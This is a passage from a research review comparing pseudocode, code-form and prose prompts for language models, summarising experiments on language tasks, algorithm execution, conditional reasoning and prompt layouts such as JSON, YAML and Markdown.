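The docstring and comments clearly help. Removing them from the pseudocode lowered CodeGen's score by 2.7 points, and adding them to the prose raised it by 3.9. The prose with these additions still scored 12 points below the full pseudocode, and Mishra and colleagues conclude that the instructions in the pseudocode are clearer. The evidence is weaker for BLOOM, where pseudocode without comments beat prose with comments by only 1.4 points, so the extra explanation mattered about as much as the code for that model.

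The last two rows are the strangest. Two worked examples in prose were almost useless, but the same kind of examples written as calls to a function named `func` brought CodeGen up to 0.215, the same score as with full prose instructions. The name `func` carries no information about the task, but the calls show where the answer begins and what kind of thing it is. This apparently added about 20 points for a model that otherwise failed to give a usable answer. A descriptive function name added another 5 points.

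The pseudocode's instructions must also have contributed something, because the full pseudocode with no examples did better on classification than any of the prompts with two examples. But the study had no prose prompt that ended with an equally strong cue, such as "Answer (yes or no):", so it can't show how much of the 16-point gain came from how the task was stated.

In question answering, BLOOM 7B scored higher with prose when the answer was a phrase from a passage (ROUGE-L of 0.227 against 0.184) and higher with pseudocode on multiple-choice questions (0.201 against 0.143). The researchers note that the pseudocode for a passage question may be a single call, `get_answer_from_passage`, which adds no information to the prose instruction. Multiple-choice instructions must specify more, because the model may have to return the letter of an option, its text, or both. CodeGen did better with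 pseudocode on both kinds of question, possibly because it was better at Python than BLOOM.

A few of the 132 tasks involve an algorithm, such as testing whether a number is prime, but the averages combine them with dozens that don't. The researchers also warn that better reasoning in larger models might reduce the benefit of pseudocode, but they did not test this.

### Larger models and worked examples

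Earlier the same year, *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts* (Zhang, Dugan and colleagues, 2023) had reported a less favourable result. It compared code and prose prompts on 12 well-known benchmarks with three OpenAI models. These were davinci, the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3; code-davinci-002, which was trained on both text and code; and text-davinci-002, a version of code-davinci-002 that OpenAI had tuned on human demonstrations of following instructions.

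Their code prompts contain hardly any procedure. They put the instructions and the data into variables and leave the last variable for the model to fill in, as in this invented example:

```
"""Put the two steps in the right order to reach the goal"""

# what the person wants to do
goal = "Repot a houseplant"
# one of the steps
step0 = "press down the fresh soil"
# the other step
step1 = "loosen the old roots"
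# the two steps in order
order =
```

With code-davinci-002, code prompts beat prose prompts on 3 of the 12 tasks. On one of these, judging film reviews, the score rose only from 94.5% to 95.1%, well within the expected error for 1,000 test items. Code was clearly better on the other two, raising accuracy from 62.2% to 72.7% at putting two steps in order and from 60.7% to 71.6% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. With text-davinci-002, code did better on 5 tasks but scored 14 points lower than prose on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. The original GPT-3 did better with code on 3 of the 10 tasks whose examples fitted into its prompt.

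Zhang and colleagues could not find a rule that predicts where code helps. Code lowered the accuracy of code-davinci-002 by 2.6 points on choosing the step that serves a goal, even though that task uses the same how-to articles as putting two steps in order. Accuracy also varied with the style of code, and the best and worst of four styles were nearly 14 points apart on the ordering task and WinoGrande. For the main comparison, they used the style with the best average rank on these 12 tasks, which should have favoured code, but prose still did better most of the time.

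The two studies differ in their tasks, models and prompt construction, so no single difference can fully explain their contrasting results. The most important difference is probably the use of worked examples. Mishra and colleagues gave none in their main comparison, while Zhang and colleagues filled each prompt with as many as fitted into 4,000 tokens. After many questions with one-word answers, a model can infer that the next answer should also be one word, without Python code to specify it. Size may also matter, since the GPT-3 models were at least 25 times larger than BLOOM 7B, assuming the two later GPT-3 models are about as large as the original. Finally, a prompt that only labels its data gives the model less guidance than one with steps and conditions, even vague ones.

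*CODE4STRUCT* (Wang, Li and Ji, 2022) compared code and text prompts on a structured-output task, using different numbers of examples. Models had to identify who or what played each role in an event. In "The army flew supplies to the port", the army is the agent, the supplies are the cargo and the port is the destination. The code prompt defined each type of event as a Python class, a template with a slot for every role, and the model filled in the slots. One text prompt imitated the code's layout in words, and another used a natural sentence with gaps in it.

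With no examples, code-davinci-002 scored an F1 of 36 out of 100 with code, 38 with the imitation and 0 with the natural sentence. The 0 was mainly because the model didn't produce the required structure. With 20 examples, it scored 58.5 with code, 54.9 with the imitation and 56.1 with the natural sentence. The gap between code and natural text therefore shrank from 36 points to 2.4 when the prompt included examples of what the output should look like.

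The effect of instruction tuning on the gap is less clear. Both teams found that code had a larger advantage with text-davinci-002 than with code-davinci-002, although OpenAI had tuned the former on text instructions. Its successor, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained further with reinforcement learning based on human preferences, scored 60.4 with code and 20 examples, 60.8 with the natural sentence and 52.6 with the imitation. Code therefore scored 0.4 points below one text prompt and 7.8 points above the other, so its measured advantage depends on which of them represents prose.

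### Rules rewritten as conditions

Code should have more to offer where a task has explicit rules. Puerto, Tutek and colleagues (2024), in *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs*, tested this on questions whose answers depend on conditions in a text, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Their method has two stages. The model first translates the text and the question into code, with a variable for each important fact and an if-block for each condition, and keeps the original sentences as comments. It then receives that code as a prompt and answers in ordinary language. Nothing runs the code. For an invented grant rule, the translation might look like this:

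```
# I live with my partner, who is 70. Can I claim the grant?
lives_alone = False
partner_over_66 = True
can_claim_grant = None    # the question

# You can claim if you live alone or your partner is over 66.
if lives_alone or partner_over_66:
    can_claim_grant = True
```

The team compared this with the original text on GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B, which are larger or newer than the models in the 2023 pseudocode experiment. Both prompts included one worked example for each type of answer and asked for reasoning before the answer. The questions came from ConditionalQA, which has long documents; ShARC, which has short rules; and three parts of BoardgameQA, whose made-up games have conflicting rules and need one, two or three steps of reasoning.

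Code prompts scored higher than prose prompts in 11 of the 15 comparisons on the test questions, by an average of 8.5 F1 points. In the rest, they scored lower by an average of 4.2 points. The largest gain was on the three-step board-game questions, where GPT-3.5's score rose from 27.8 with prose to 50.3 with code. Code prompts did worst on ConditionalQA, where they scored lower with two of the three models. Puerto and colleagues say the advantage is narrower there because the test depends more on understanding language. On the separate development questions, which the team ran twice, code prompts scored higher in 10 of 15 comparisons.

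Some of the gain may come from a change in how often the models gave each answer. With text prompts, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral answered "not enough information" too often, while Mistral never gave that answer on the one-step questions. Correcting such a bias can raise F1 considerably, even if the model doesn't reason any better about the rules.

The method also makes the model go through the problem twice, because it has to restate everything before answering. To separate the effect of restating from that of code syntax, the team tested several variations with GPT-3.5. The table shows how many F1 points each variation scored below the code prompt on the development questions. The figures for the original text are differences between two-run averages, and the others each come from a single run.

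| Prompt | ConditionalQA | Board game, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.1 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 16.1 |
| Text plus a list of simple statements | 2.7 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| Code translated back into plain sentences | 4.7 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Code with meaningless names | 1.6 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Unrelated code with the original comments | 3.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Code without the original text in comments | 14.0 (yes/no questions only) | 16.7 | 16.2 | 5.2 |

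The most useful row is the translation of the code back into plain sentences, which keeps the facts and conditions that the code made explicit but drops the syntax. Because this version always scored below the code, Puerto and colleagues conclude that the syntax itself helps, though it seems to help only a little. On the board-game questions, the plain sentences scored at most 5.4 points below the code, which had scored 15 to 22 points above the original text. On this evidence, roughly three quarters or more of the gain came from restating the rules as explicit conditions, which a writer can also do in prose. The exception is ConditionalQA, where the plain sentences scored below even the original text.

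The rows for meaningless names and unrelated code show that the meaning of the code also matters. Oddly, prompts with unrelated code still beat the original text by 6 to 13 points on the board games. The researchers think the model learned to ignore code that didn't fit and relied on the comments, but then it should have scored about the same as with text alone. The text scores may have been low by chance. Their standard deviations on the two- and three-step questions were 10 and 13 points over just two runs, so all of these comparisons are weakly supported.

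The team's preferred explanation is that code helps a model keep track of facts. They interrupted GPT-3.5 after each sentence of its reasoning and asked about the current state of every important fact. On ConditionalQA questions it later answered correctly, it got 71% of these checks wrong with text prompts and 4% with code prompts. This gap is not decisive, because it is hard to see how a model with 71% of its facts wrong could have answered correctly. With text, it also made more of these errors on questions it answered correctly than on those it got wrong. The checks were also worded differently, asking whether a statement was true with text and for the value of a variable with code. Naming each fact as a variable may make it easier to report without making the reasoning more reliable.

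Translating documents into code can introduce mistakes. The researchers checked ten translations of ConditionalQA documents per model and found 8 perfect ones from GPT-3.5, 6 from Mixtral and 4 from Mistral. In all of its errors, Mixtral gave a conclusion without its condition, as if it had turned the grant rule into `can_claim_grant = True`. The comments still contained the correct rule, which may be why removing them did so much harm.

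### Newer models

All of these results come from older models. OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in March 2023, before Zhang and colleagues published, so outsiders can't repeat their main experiment. The other models are far weaker than current ones. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that repeats the comparison of pseudocode and prose on a broad set of language tasks with current instruction-tuned or reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering). It is therefore unclear whether pseudocode still helps on such tasks.

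The closest recent work, Dovdon's *PromptMN* (2026), proposes a notation that marks the parts of a prompt with keywords such as `%goal`, `%if` and `%repeat`, and demonstrates it without a prose version for comparison. Four models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, received a procedure in this notation for testing whether a number is prime. All four correctly answered "true" for 23, but any of them could have given that answer from memory. Dovdon acknowledges that the notation still needs a controlled benchmark. He also mentions a 2025 study in which several of Mishra's colleagues trained models to write pseudocode before responding, but that approach changes the model as well as the prompt.

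Two other recent tests suggest that any remaining effect of form could be small. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports 15 trials in which a coding agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a software design in prose or in one of several structured notations. Average scores ranged from 8.33 to 8.50, with prose at 8.42, and scores varied more between trials of the same notation than these averages did. Prose also used less than half as many tokens as the notation with the highest average. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested only layout and found that neither plain text nor Markdown, a simple formatting language, was reliably better across five models. However, neither test used pseudocode, and the design trials are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

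A good retest would need tasks that current models have not seen, which excludes the original 132. It would also need to list the permitted answers in both prompts and count unusable answers separately from wrong ones, so that a model's failure to produce a label is not mistaken for a failure to understand prose.

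## Comparisons of code-form and prose prompts on algorithmic tasks

When a task is itself an algorithm, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network, researchers can run it on a computer and check the model's answer, and often its intermediate steps, against the result. Such tasks should therefore show more clearly whether code helps a model follow a procedure than tasks like judging film reviews, where the right answer is partly a matter of opinion. The comparisons so far disagree. In one, pseudocode guided models better than prose did. In another, GPT-4 gave no wrong answers on 26 textbook algorithms when prompted in prose, but solved only about 65% of the same problems when prompted in Python. In both, the more successful prompt made the model write down intermediate values, which probably matters more than the choice between code and prose.

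### One program for a whole task

*Language Models as Compilers* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Think-and-Execute. In the Think stage, a model looks at a few questions from a task, works out their shared logic and writes it as one pseudocode program, which is used for every question in the task. In the Execute stage, a model receives that program with a single question and generates what the program would print, without an interpreter.

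For a task in which people swap objects, the program might look like this invented one:

```
def who_holds_what(start, swaps, person):
    # everyone starts with one object
    holding = start
    print("Start:", holding)
    # carry out the swaps in order
    for a, b in swaps:
        exchange holding[a] and holding[b]
        print(a, "and", b, "swap:", holding)
    print("Answer:", holding[person])
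```

Suppose Ana has a drum, Ben a flute and Cleo a harp. Ana swaps with Ben, then Ben swaps with Cleo, and the question is what Ben has now. A correct simulation reads:

```
Start: Ana drum, Ben flute, Cleo harp
Ana and Ben swap: Ana flute, Ben drum, Cleo harp
Ben and Cleo swap: Ana flute, Ben harp, Cleo drum
Answer: harp
```

Each print statement makes the model write down who holds what, so it can read the current state from the last line instead of retracing all the earlier swaps.

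The team used seven tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which earlier language models had done worse than the average human rater. The models had to track swapped objects, close a series of brackets, decide whether a walk ends where it started, name the shape that a set of drawing commands produces, answer questions about coloured objects, work out when someone was free to visit a place, and decide who is telling the truth in a chain of accusations.

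Think-and-Execute did better than chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step in prose. It also did better than program-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes a separate program for each question and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter runs each program as written, so wrong answers must come from the programs, and Chae and colleagues argue that models find it hard to write a correct program on the fly. The advantage over separate programs therefore comes from following a better procedure. Pseudocode can also leave a step like "read the swaps from the question" to the model's judgement, whereas Python needs exact code for it.

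In the prose comparison, the first model wrote its plan in sentences after seeing human-written example plans that contained about as much information as the pseudocode examples. Pseudocode still worked better, even though these models were trained to follow instructions in ordinary language. However, only the examples had matching content. The model wrote a new plan for each task, and its prose plan may have left out a step or a value that its pseudocode included. The result can't show whether pseudocode led to a better procedure or to better execution of the same one.

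Some of the advantage seems to come from the print statements. Chae and colleagues found that printing intermediate values was crucial in pseudocode that people had written for the tasks. Accuracy also fell when they removed the comments and replaced the variable names with letters such as X and Y. The printed values record the state, while the names and comments explain what each step is for. A prose plan can do both. For example, "After each swap, write down who holds what" serves the same purpose as the second print statement. Step-by-step reasoning also helps without a plan. GPT-3.5-Turbo did 11.1% better on average when they asked it to reason this way than when they asked for the answer alone.

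### Textbook algorithms in prose and in Python

In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave models the whole procedure, so the models did not have to devise an algorithm. They took 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, wrote each as numbered steps in prose and generated ten random inputs for it. The inputs were typically lists of nine or ten items, with fewer items for complicated algorithms. For comparison, they replaced the prose steps with a Python program and kept the same inputs.

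Of the 30 algorithms, 26 need only simple arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for some of them.

| Algorithm | GPT-4, prose | GPT-4, Python | GPT-3.5-Turbo, prose | GPT-3.5-Turbo, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Binary search | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Heapsort | 100 | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
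| Topological sorting | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Floyd–Warshall shortest paths | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 26 | 100 | 65 | 35 | 27 |

When prompted with Python code, GPT-4 scored 100% on 7 of the 26 algorithms and 0% on 2. On a separate task, finding the length of the longest sequence of letters that two short strings share, it scored 100% with prose prompts, while earlier researchers had got 69% with code.

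The apparent advantage of prose here may not be due to form alone, because the prompts also differ in content. In the prose version of binary search, the first step is to calculate the middle position and print it along with both ends of the range. The prose prompts also include instructions to number the lines of working and not skip steps, and they supply the first line. Where an algorithm compares two numbers, they sometimes include an instruction to subtract one from the other and check the sign. The Python programs specify the same algorithms without this record keeping. The prose is also close to pseudocode, with steps like "If l <= r, go back to Step 1".

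The 35-point gap is therefore probably due more to writing out state than to using prose. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the gap also arises because a model reading Python must first work out things that their steps state outright, such as which line comes next. If so, the advantage comes from stating the jumps explicitly, which numbered pseudocode could also do. A fairer comparison would have used a Python program with a print statement after every state change.

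For five of the algorithms, the team also checked the intermediate values. Given prose instructions, GPT-4 made no mistakes in them. Given Python, it got all of them right in only two of ten runs of an algorithm that builds an optimal search tree, and its final answers were right just as often. Text-davinci-003 scored zero on bubble sort from Python, even though it wrote every intermediate list correctly in six of ten runs. The last of those lists is the sorted list, so the model had found the answer in those runs and probably failed only to repeat it on the last line in the exact form that the scoring required.

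The other four algorithms need heavier arithmetic, with decimals or functions such as sines. They are least-squares line fitting, the discrete Fourier transform, and two methods of finding the smallest polygon that encloses a set of points. GPT-4 and both GPT-3.5 models scored 0% on all four, even though the team accepted answers within 0.1 of the correct value. GPT-4 followed the steps in order, but when it couldn't do a calculation, it wrote down a plausible number and continued as if the number were right. Because it already had the right procedure, rewriting that procedure as code is unlikely to help unless an interpreter runs the code.

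GPT-4's perfect score on the other 26 algorithms also calls for caution. By the bound given earlier for repeated runs, its error rate on any one algorithm could still be as high as 26% after ten right answers out of ten. Across all 26, it answered 260 out of 260 correctly, so its average error rate is probably about 1% at most for inputs this small.

### Changing the form of the reasoning

*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025) pairs everyday reasoning problems with programs of the same structure. It extends the tests of program simulation in the group's earlier *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024). In an invented example of such a pair, the prose version says that Ana has five coins and Ben has two, that Ana gives Ben three, and asks how many Ben has. The code version is `a = 5; b = 2;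 a -= 3; b += 3` and asks for the value of `b`. Both have the answer 5, but the code states each operation, while a reader of the story has to know that a gift takes from one person and adds to the other. If a model does better on the code version, as GPT-3.5-Turbo reportedly did, the reason may be only that it doesn't have to translate the story into operations, not that it executes the steps any better.

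Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, let models devise their own procedures and varied how those procedures were expressed and executed. Six models each attempted 1,113 problems from 40 algorithmic tasks three times. One prompt asked for reasoning in prose and forbade code. Another asked the model to write a Python program and then work out the program's result in text. The researchers also ran the same programs through an interpreter.

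Prose reasoning gave the right answer 17.2% of the time, simulated code 17.4%, and code run by an interpreter 48.8%. The difference between prose and simulated code is negligible (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61 percentage points). Writing a procedure as code apparently makes no difference when the model has to execute it without an interpreter.

Because the models simulated the same programs that the interpreter ran, the results also separate errors in the programs from errors in executing them. The program gave the right answer in 48.8% of attempts when the interpreter ran it, so about half of the attempts had a faulty program. The models successfully simulated about a third of the working programs, or 15.8% of all attempts. In another 1.6% of attempts, they reached the right answer although the program failed.

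Tong and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear model, that code can do no worse than prose. In this model a piece of reasoning has a core, which determines the answer, and some irrelevant wording *U*. They assume that prose has the same irrelevant variation as code plus some more, so that

U_prose = U_code + η

where η is random and averages zero whatever the core and the code's wording are. If *U* is a single number and a predictor gives it weight *v*, the expected squared error is

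error = core error + v² × Var(U)

Since Var(U_prose) = Var(U_code) + Var(η), prose can only add to the error. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption behind the equation. The team acknowledges that the proof no longer applies if prose sometimes conveys something useful that the code leaves out.

A further experiment gives better support. The team had models translate their programs into prose, then supplied the translation as reasoning for the same problem. Accuracy was about the same as with reasoning written in prose from the start, which suggests that the two forms contained much the same useful information.

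Most of the problems were too hard for these models, which were mainly small or cheap, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. At 17% accuracy, long calculations may be too hard whatever form the reasoning takes, which would hide any difference between forms, though the team reports broadly similar results for stronger models on a subset. A procedure supplied by a user might also work differently from one the model has just written. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with Chae and colleagues' result unless their pseudocode helped because of its content, such as a plan for the whole task and instructions to print the state.

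### Code rewritten as prose instructions

In *LogicIF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned programs that solve difficult simulation problems from programming competitions into prose instructions. Their benchmark, LogicIFEval, has 426 instructions averaging 662 words.

A language model first replaces the names in each function with generic ones that don't reveal the original problem. It also complicates the logic and adds state trackers, which count things like how many times a loop repeats. OpenAI's o4-mini then describes the function in conversational prose, checks the description against the code and revises it, for up to three rounds. Finally, an interpreter runs the function on test inputs to get the correct outputs and counter values.

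One function in the paper goes through a list of numbers from largest to smallest, adding each to a running total, and discards the smallest number so far whenever the total falls below zero. The model has to report how many numbers remain, how many the function discarded, and the most it held at once. The model sees only the prose and may not write code or use tools. It has followed an instruction only if every output and counter is right on all of the roughly seven test inputs for that instruction.

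| Model | All outputs right (%) | All counters right (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 85.0 |
| o3 | 90.9 | 85.9 | 82.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning first | 87.3 | 74.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.8 | 65.5 | 58.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, answering directly | 62.9 | 50.9 | 43.9 |
| GPT-4o | 35.2 | 27.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.2 | 11.3 | 6.8 |

GPT-5's score shows that prose can describe an intricate procedure precisely enough for a strong model to execute it, and newer models would probably do better. With the same prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 26 points higher when it could reason at length before answering, a larger gain than most of those that other studies attribute to pseudocode.

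The counters catch errors that a test of final answers would miss. One function repeatedly splits a list in half and records how deep the splitting goes. A model added two to the depth for the right half when it should have added one for either half, so it reported a depth of 5 instead of 3, but its main output was still correct. On about 21% of the instructions, GPT-4.1-mini got all the outputs right but a counter wrong. This doesn't always mean that it departed from the procedure, because it may have followed the steps and miscounted.

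The team used GPT-4.1 to sort the failures of several models into five types. The most common were mistakes in control flow (such as repeating a loop too often), mistakes in tracking values, and misreadings of the instruction. Control-flow mistakes made up 53.5% of the failures of Gemma 3 27B, a small open model from Google, while tracking mistakes made up 38.8% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Omitted steps and steps in the wrong order were mostly under 10% each. A misreading means that the model chose the wrong procedure, while the other two common types are usually execution errors. The breakdown is not a reliable guide to this difference, because the types overlap, as the team says, and some labels are doubtful. For example, the depth error above counts as a misreading, but the model may have lost track of the depth.

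The team never tested the original functions as prompts, so the scores can't show whether code would have worked better. They chose prose because people mostly give instructions to agents that way. Testing the functions too would be easy, and the two forms would match unusually well in content. Pairs of reviewers, all co-authors, compared a sample of 136 instructions with the code line by line and judged about 97% to be complete and correct. Both versions would need to require the same counters and the same amount of written working.

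### Pseudocode as a plan for a program

A model can also write pseudocode before it writes a program. An interpreter runs the program, so the model doesn't write out state during execution, and any gain must come from choosing a better procedure or translating it into code more accurately. *Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026) tested this on 300 programming tasks. Its system, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes pseudocode from the task description, uses both to write a Python program, then generates tests and runs the program on them. GPT-5 gave the system a score of 4.78 out of 5, compared with 4.31 when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the program directly.

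Using one model for both is a sensible control, and both versions start from the same task description. However, only the longer process includes writing and running tests, so the pseudocode may not be the cause of the improvement. The benchmark could have settled this, because each task comes with its own pseudocode. The researchers describe three settings in which a model receives the description, the pseudocode or both, but they publish no separate results for them.

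The scoring may also favour the longer process. One of the six criteria is how closely a program follows the benchmark's pseudocode, which Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote. When the same model writes new pseudocode for the task, it will probably choose similar steps, so the resulting program will score higher on that criterion even if another algorithm would have worked just as well.

High marks don't reliably mean that a program works. Human reviewers gave the system's programs for hard tasks an average of 4.69 out of 5 for correctness, but those programs passed only 71% of their tests. Another reason for doubt is that the baselines include "Claude 3.5 Opus", a model that Anthropic never released. The most useful missing number is the test pass rate for direct generation, without which it is unclear whether writing pseudocode first produced more working programs.

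## Experiments that change only the layout or only the information

Rewriting an instruction as pseudocode usually changes the information in it as well as its layout. For example, Dovdon points out that the pseudocode Mishra and colleagues tested added typed functions, docstrings and calls to subtasks. If a model then scores higher, the cause may be the layout, the added information, the loss of a vague phrase or the longer prompt. Experiments that vary one of these at a time suggest that missing information lowers performance a lot. Layout alone matters much less to recent models, although a particular layout occasionally makes a particular model fail outright.

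### Four prompts instead of two

A clean test needs at least four prompts, a sparse and a complete version in each form. For ties in the vote count, they might contain these lines:

| | Sparse | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | Eliminate the candidate with the fewest ballots. | Eliminate the candidate with the fewest ballots. In a tie, eliminate the one whose name comes last in the alphabet. |
| Pseudocode | `remove fewest(remaining)` | `remove fewest(remaining, tie = last in alphabet)` |

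Suppose sparse prose scores 60%, complete prose 78%, sparse pseudocode 62% and complete pseudocode 80%. A study that compares only sparse prose with complete pseudocode will find a 20-point gain, but 18 of those points come from adding the tie rule. If sparse pseudocode scored 72% instead, switching from prose to pseudocode would add 12 points without the tie rule and 2 points with it. Pseudocode would then seem to help the model guess a missing rule more than it helps the model follow a stated one.

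Existing studies cover only some of these cells with properly matched content. The study of students' prompts varied the information but used only prose. Mishra and colleagues' partial prompts nearly cover all four cells, but none of their prose versions had an equivalent of the closing function call.

Puerto and colleagues compare three prompts: the original text, code that makes its conditions explicit, and that code translated back into sentences. The translation is a slightly unfair substitute for good prose because it turned each variable into a fragment like "Key entity: husband pass away". Their other prose control, a list of simple statements, was incomplete for the board games because they split up the facts but not the rules. Better prose might have closed more of the gap between prose and code. The advantage of code also shrank as they added worked examples, which is consistent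 with code and examples supplying some of the same information.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, measured the effect of giving agents information separately from the effect of how it is presented. They gave GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash 30 tasks, with or without skill documents, which explain how to do a kind of task. Besides the original documents, they tested rewrites that kept the essential content but presented it as general principles, procedural guidance or a checklist of steps. Compared with no document, every version raised the success rate, by 27 to 36 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 18 to 26 for DeepSeek. The checklist scored 0.7 points above the principles with GPT-5.5 and 6.7 below them with DeepSeek, and both differences could be due to chance. None of the rewrites used pseudocode, so the study only compares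 ways of presenting prose instructions.

### The same content in different layouts

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. YAML and JSON store data in labelled fields, YAML using indentation and JSON using brackets and quotation marks. Both look like code but add no steps or conditions, so they test whether a code-like appearance is enough to help.

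The team tested two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 on six benchmarks, which covered exam questions, finding names in financial documents, writing programs and translating between programming languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the percentage of working programs on HumanEval.

| Layout | MMLU: GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | HumanEval: GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
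|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 54.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 40.2 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| Markdown | 50.0 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 75.6 | 86.6 |
| YAML | 56.4 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 42.7 | 68.3 | 85.4 |
| JSON | 59.7 | 77.8 | 73.9 | 59.8 | 22.0 | 86.6 |

No layout was consistently best. JSON was best for GPT-3.5 on both benchmarks but worst for both GPT-4 models on MMLU. On a task where the model had to reconstruct a hidden function from five examples, GPT-3.5 scored 15.9 with plain text and 5.2 with Markdown. GPT-4 Turbo was the least sensitive to layout. Its HumanEval scores varied by under 4 points across layouts, compared with nearly 20 for GPT-3.5.

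With JSON, GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without writing the program. Its fall to 22%, the largest drop, therefore has little to do with programming ability. Mishra and colleagues' small models probably had a similar problem with prose, which suggests that the biggest effects of form often come from whether the model produces a usable answer.

The paper probably overstates the statistical evidence, because it picks the best and worst layouts from the results and then tests the difference between them. The largest gaps are too big to be explained by this selection. A more serious problem is that the content isn't always identical. The YAML prompt printed for the financial task lacks a sample answer and the instruction for sentences without names, both of which the other versions include. GPT-3.5 did worst with YAML on that task, though both GPT-4 models did best with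 it.

*PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) preserves the wording more carefully. It sorted the text of HumanEval's 164 problems into fixed fields, spelling mistakes included, and wrote those fields as JSON, Markdown and YAML. For a fifth version, a small Mistral model rewrote the descriptions. GPT-4o attempted each version of each problem ten times in July 2025.

| Version | Runs passed (%) | Problems passed every time (%) | Problems failed every time (%) |
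|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1 | 79.9 | 4.9 |
| Markdown | 89.0 | 78.7 | 4.9 |
| Original | 88.6 | 75.0 | 3.7 |
| YAML | 87.3 | 73.2 | 5.5 |
| Rewritten by a model | 74.8 | 63.4 | 18.3 |

The differences among the first four are not statistically significant. However, the team used tests that treat the versions as if they contained unrelated problems, and comparing the versions problem by problem would have been more sensitive. The original prompts are Python function headers with docstrings, so the experiment compares a code-form prompt with data formats, not with prose.

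The gains in speed and stability are statistically clearer but still small. GPT-4o typically answered a little over 0.2 seconds faster with the three reformatted versions. But the team ran the versions one after another over a single evening, and the answers were about equally long, so a change in the load on OpenAI's servers could explain the difference. The stability result is more convincing. The ten programs written for each problem were all identical for 15.9% of problems with JSON and 8.5% with the original, and JSON and YAML also had significantly higher ROUGE-L scores between runs. However, both measures compare the programs' wording, and two differently worded programs can do the same thing.

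Thureck and colleagues suggest that the Mistral model may have adapted the descriptions in a way that suited it but made GPT-4o perform worse. A simpler explanation is that it changed the task in some of them, which can easily happen in a rewrite meant to improve clarity. The share of problems that GPT-4o failed in all ten runs rose fivefold, as one would expect if some descriptions had become wrong. The team checked only a sample of the descriptions.

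### Lists, paragraphs and order

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gives models the same procedure as numbered steps and as a paragraph. The nearest evidence concerns lists of requirements. In He and colleagues' financial task, the plain-text prompt was a paragraph and the Markdown prompt was a bulleted list with almost the same wording. GPT-3.5 scored lower with the list than with the paragraph (28.0% against 37.2%), while GPT-4 scored higher (51.6% against 47.2%).

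*Prompt Design at Scale* is a larger and more recent test. Its author, Netanel Eliav, asked five models to write a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules, such as including or avoiding certain words. With 40 or 80 rules, four of the models, including Claude Sonnet 5, complied about equally well whether the rules were on separate lines or in prose, with differences of at most 1.1 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance was 18.1 points lower in prose with 40 rules and 10.7 points lower with 80. Many of its failed responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its own rule-checking.

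The number of rules had a far larger effect. With 80 rules, almost no response from any model satisfied all of them, whatever the layout. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) to the user's message changed compliance by up to 8.7 points, but it helped two models and hurt two others.

*EffGen* (2026), a system for running agents on small models, converts paragraphs into bullet points because small models supposedly lose track of requirements in long paragraphs. The conversion also shortens and clarifies the text, so, as with pseudocode, any improvement can't be attributed to layout alone. The earlier research the paper cites is about training on clear instructions, so it only weakly supports changing a prompt's layout.

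Numbering may matter more for procedures than these results suggest. An essay's rules all apply at once, but a procedure may need to return to an earlier step, and numbers make that instruction easier to write and follow ("go back to step 2"). A paragraph can say "count the ballots again" instead, as long as it is clear where the repetition starts.

Evidence on order is also indirect. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) gave six models instructions with seven or nine requirements and varied the order of the requirements by difficulty, measured by how often models failed each type. Putting the hardest first worked best. With seven requirements, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 met 61.0% of them in this order and 53.3% in the reverse order. Compliance with requirements about the language of the response rose from 28% to 67%, while compliance with some easier types fell. When the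 requirements arrived one message at a time, order changed compliance by about 25 points for both Llama 3 models.

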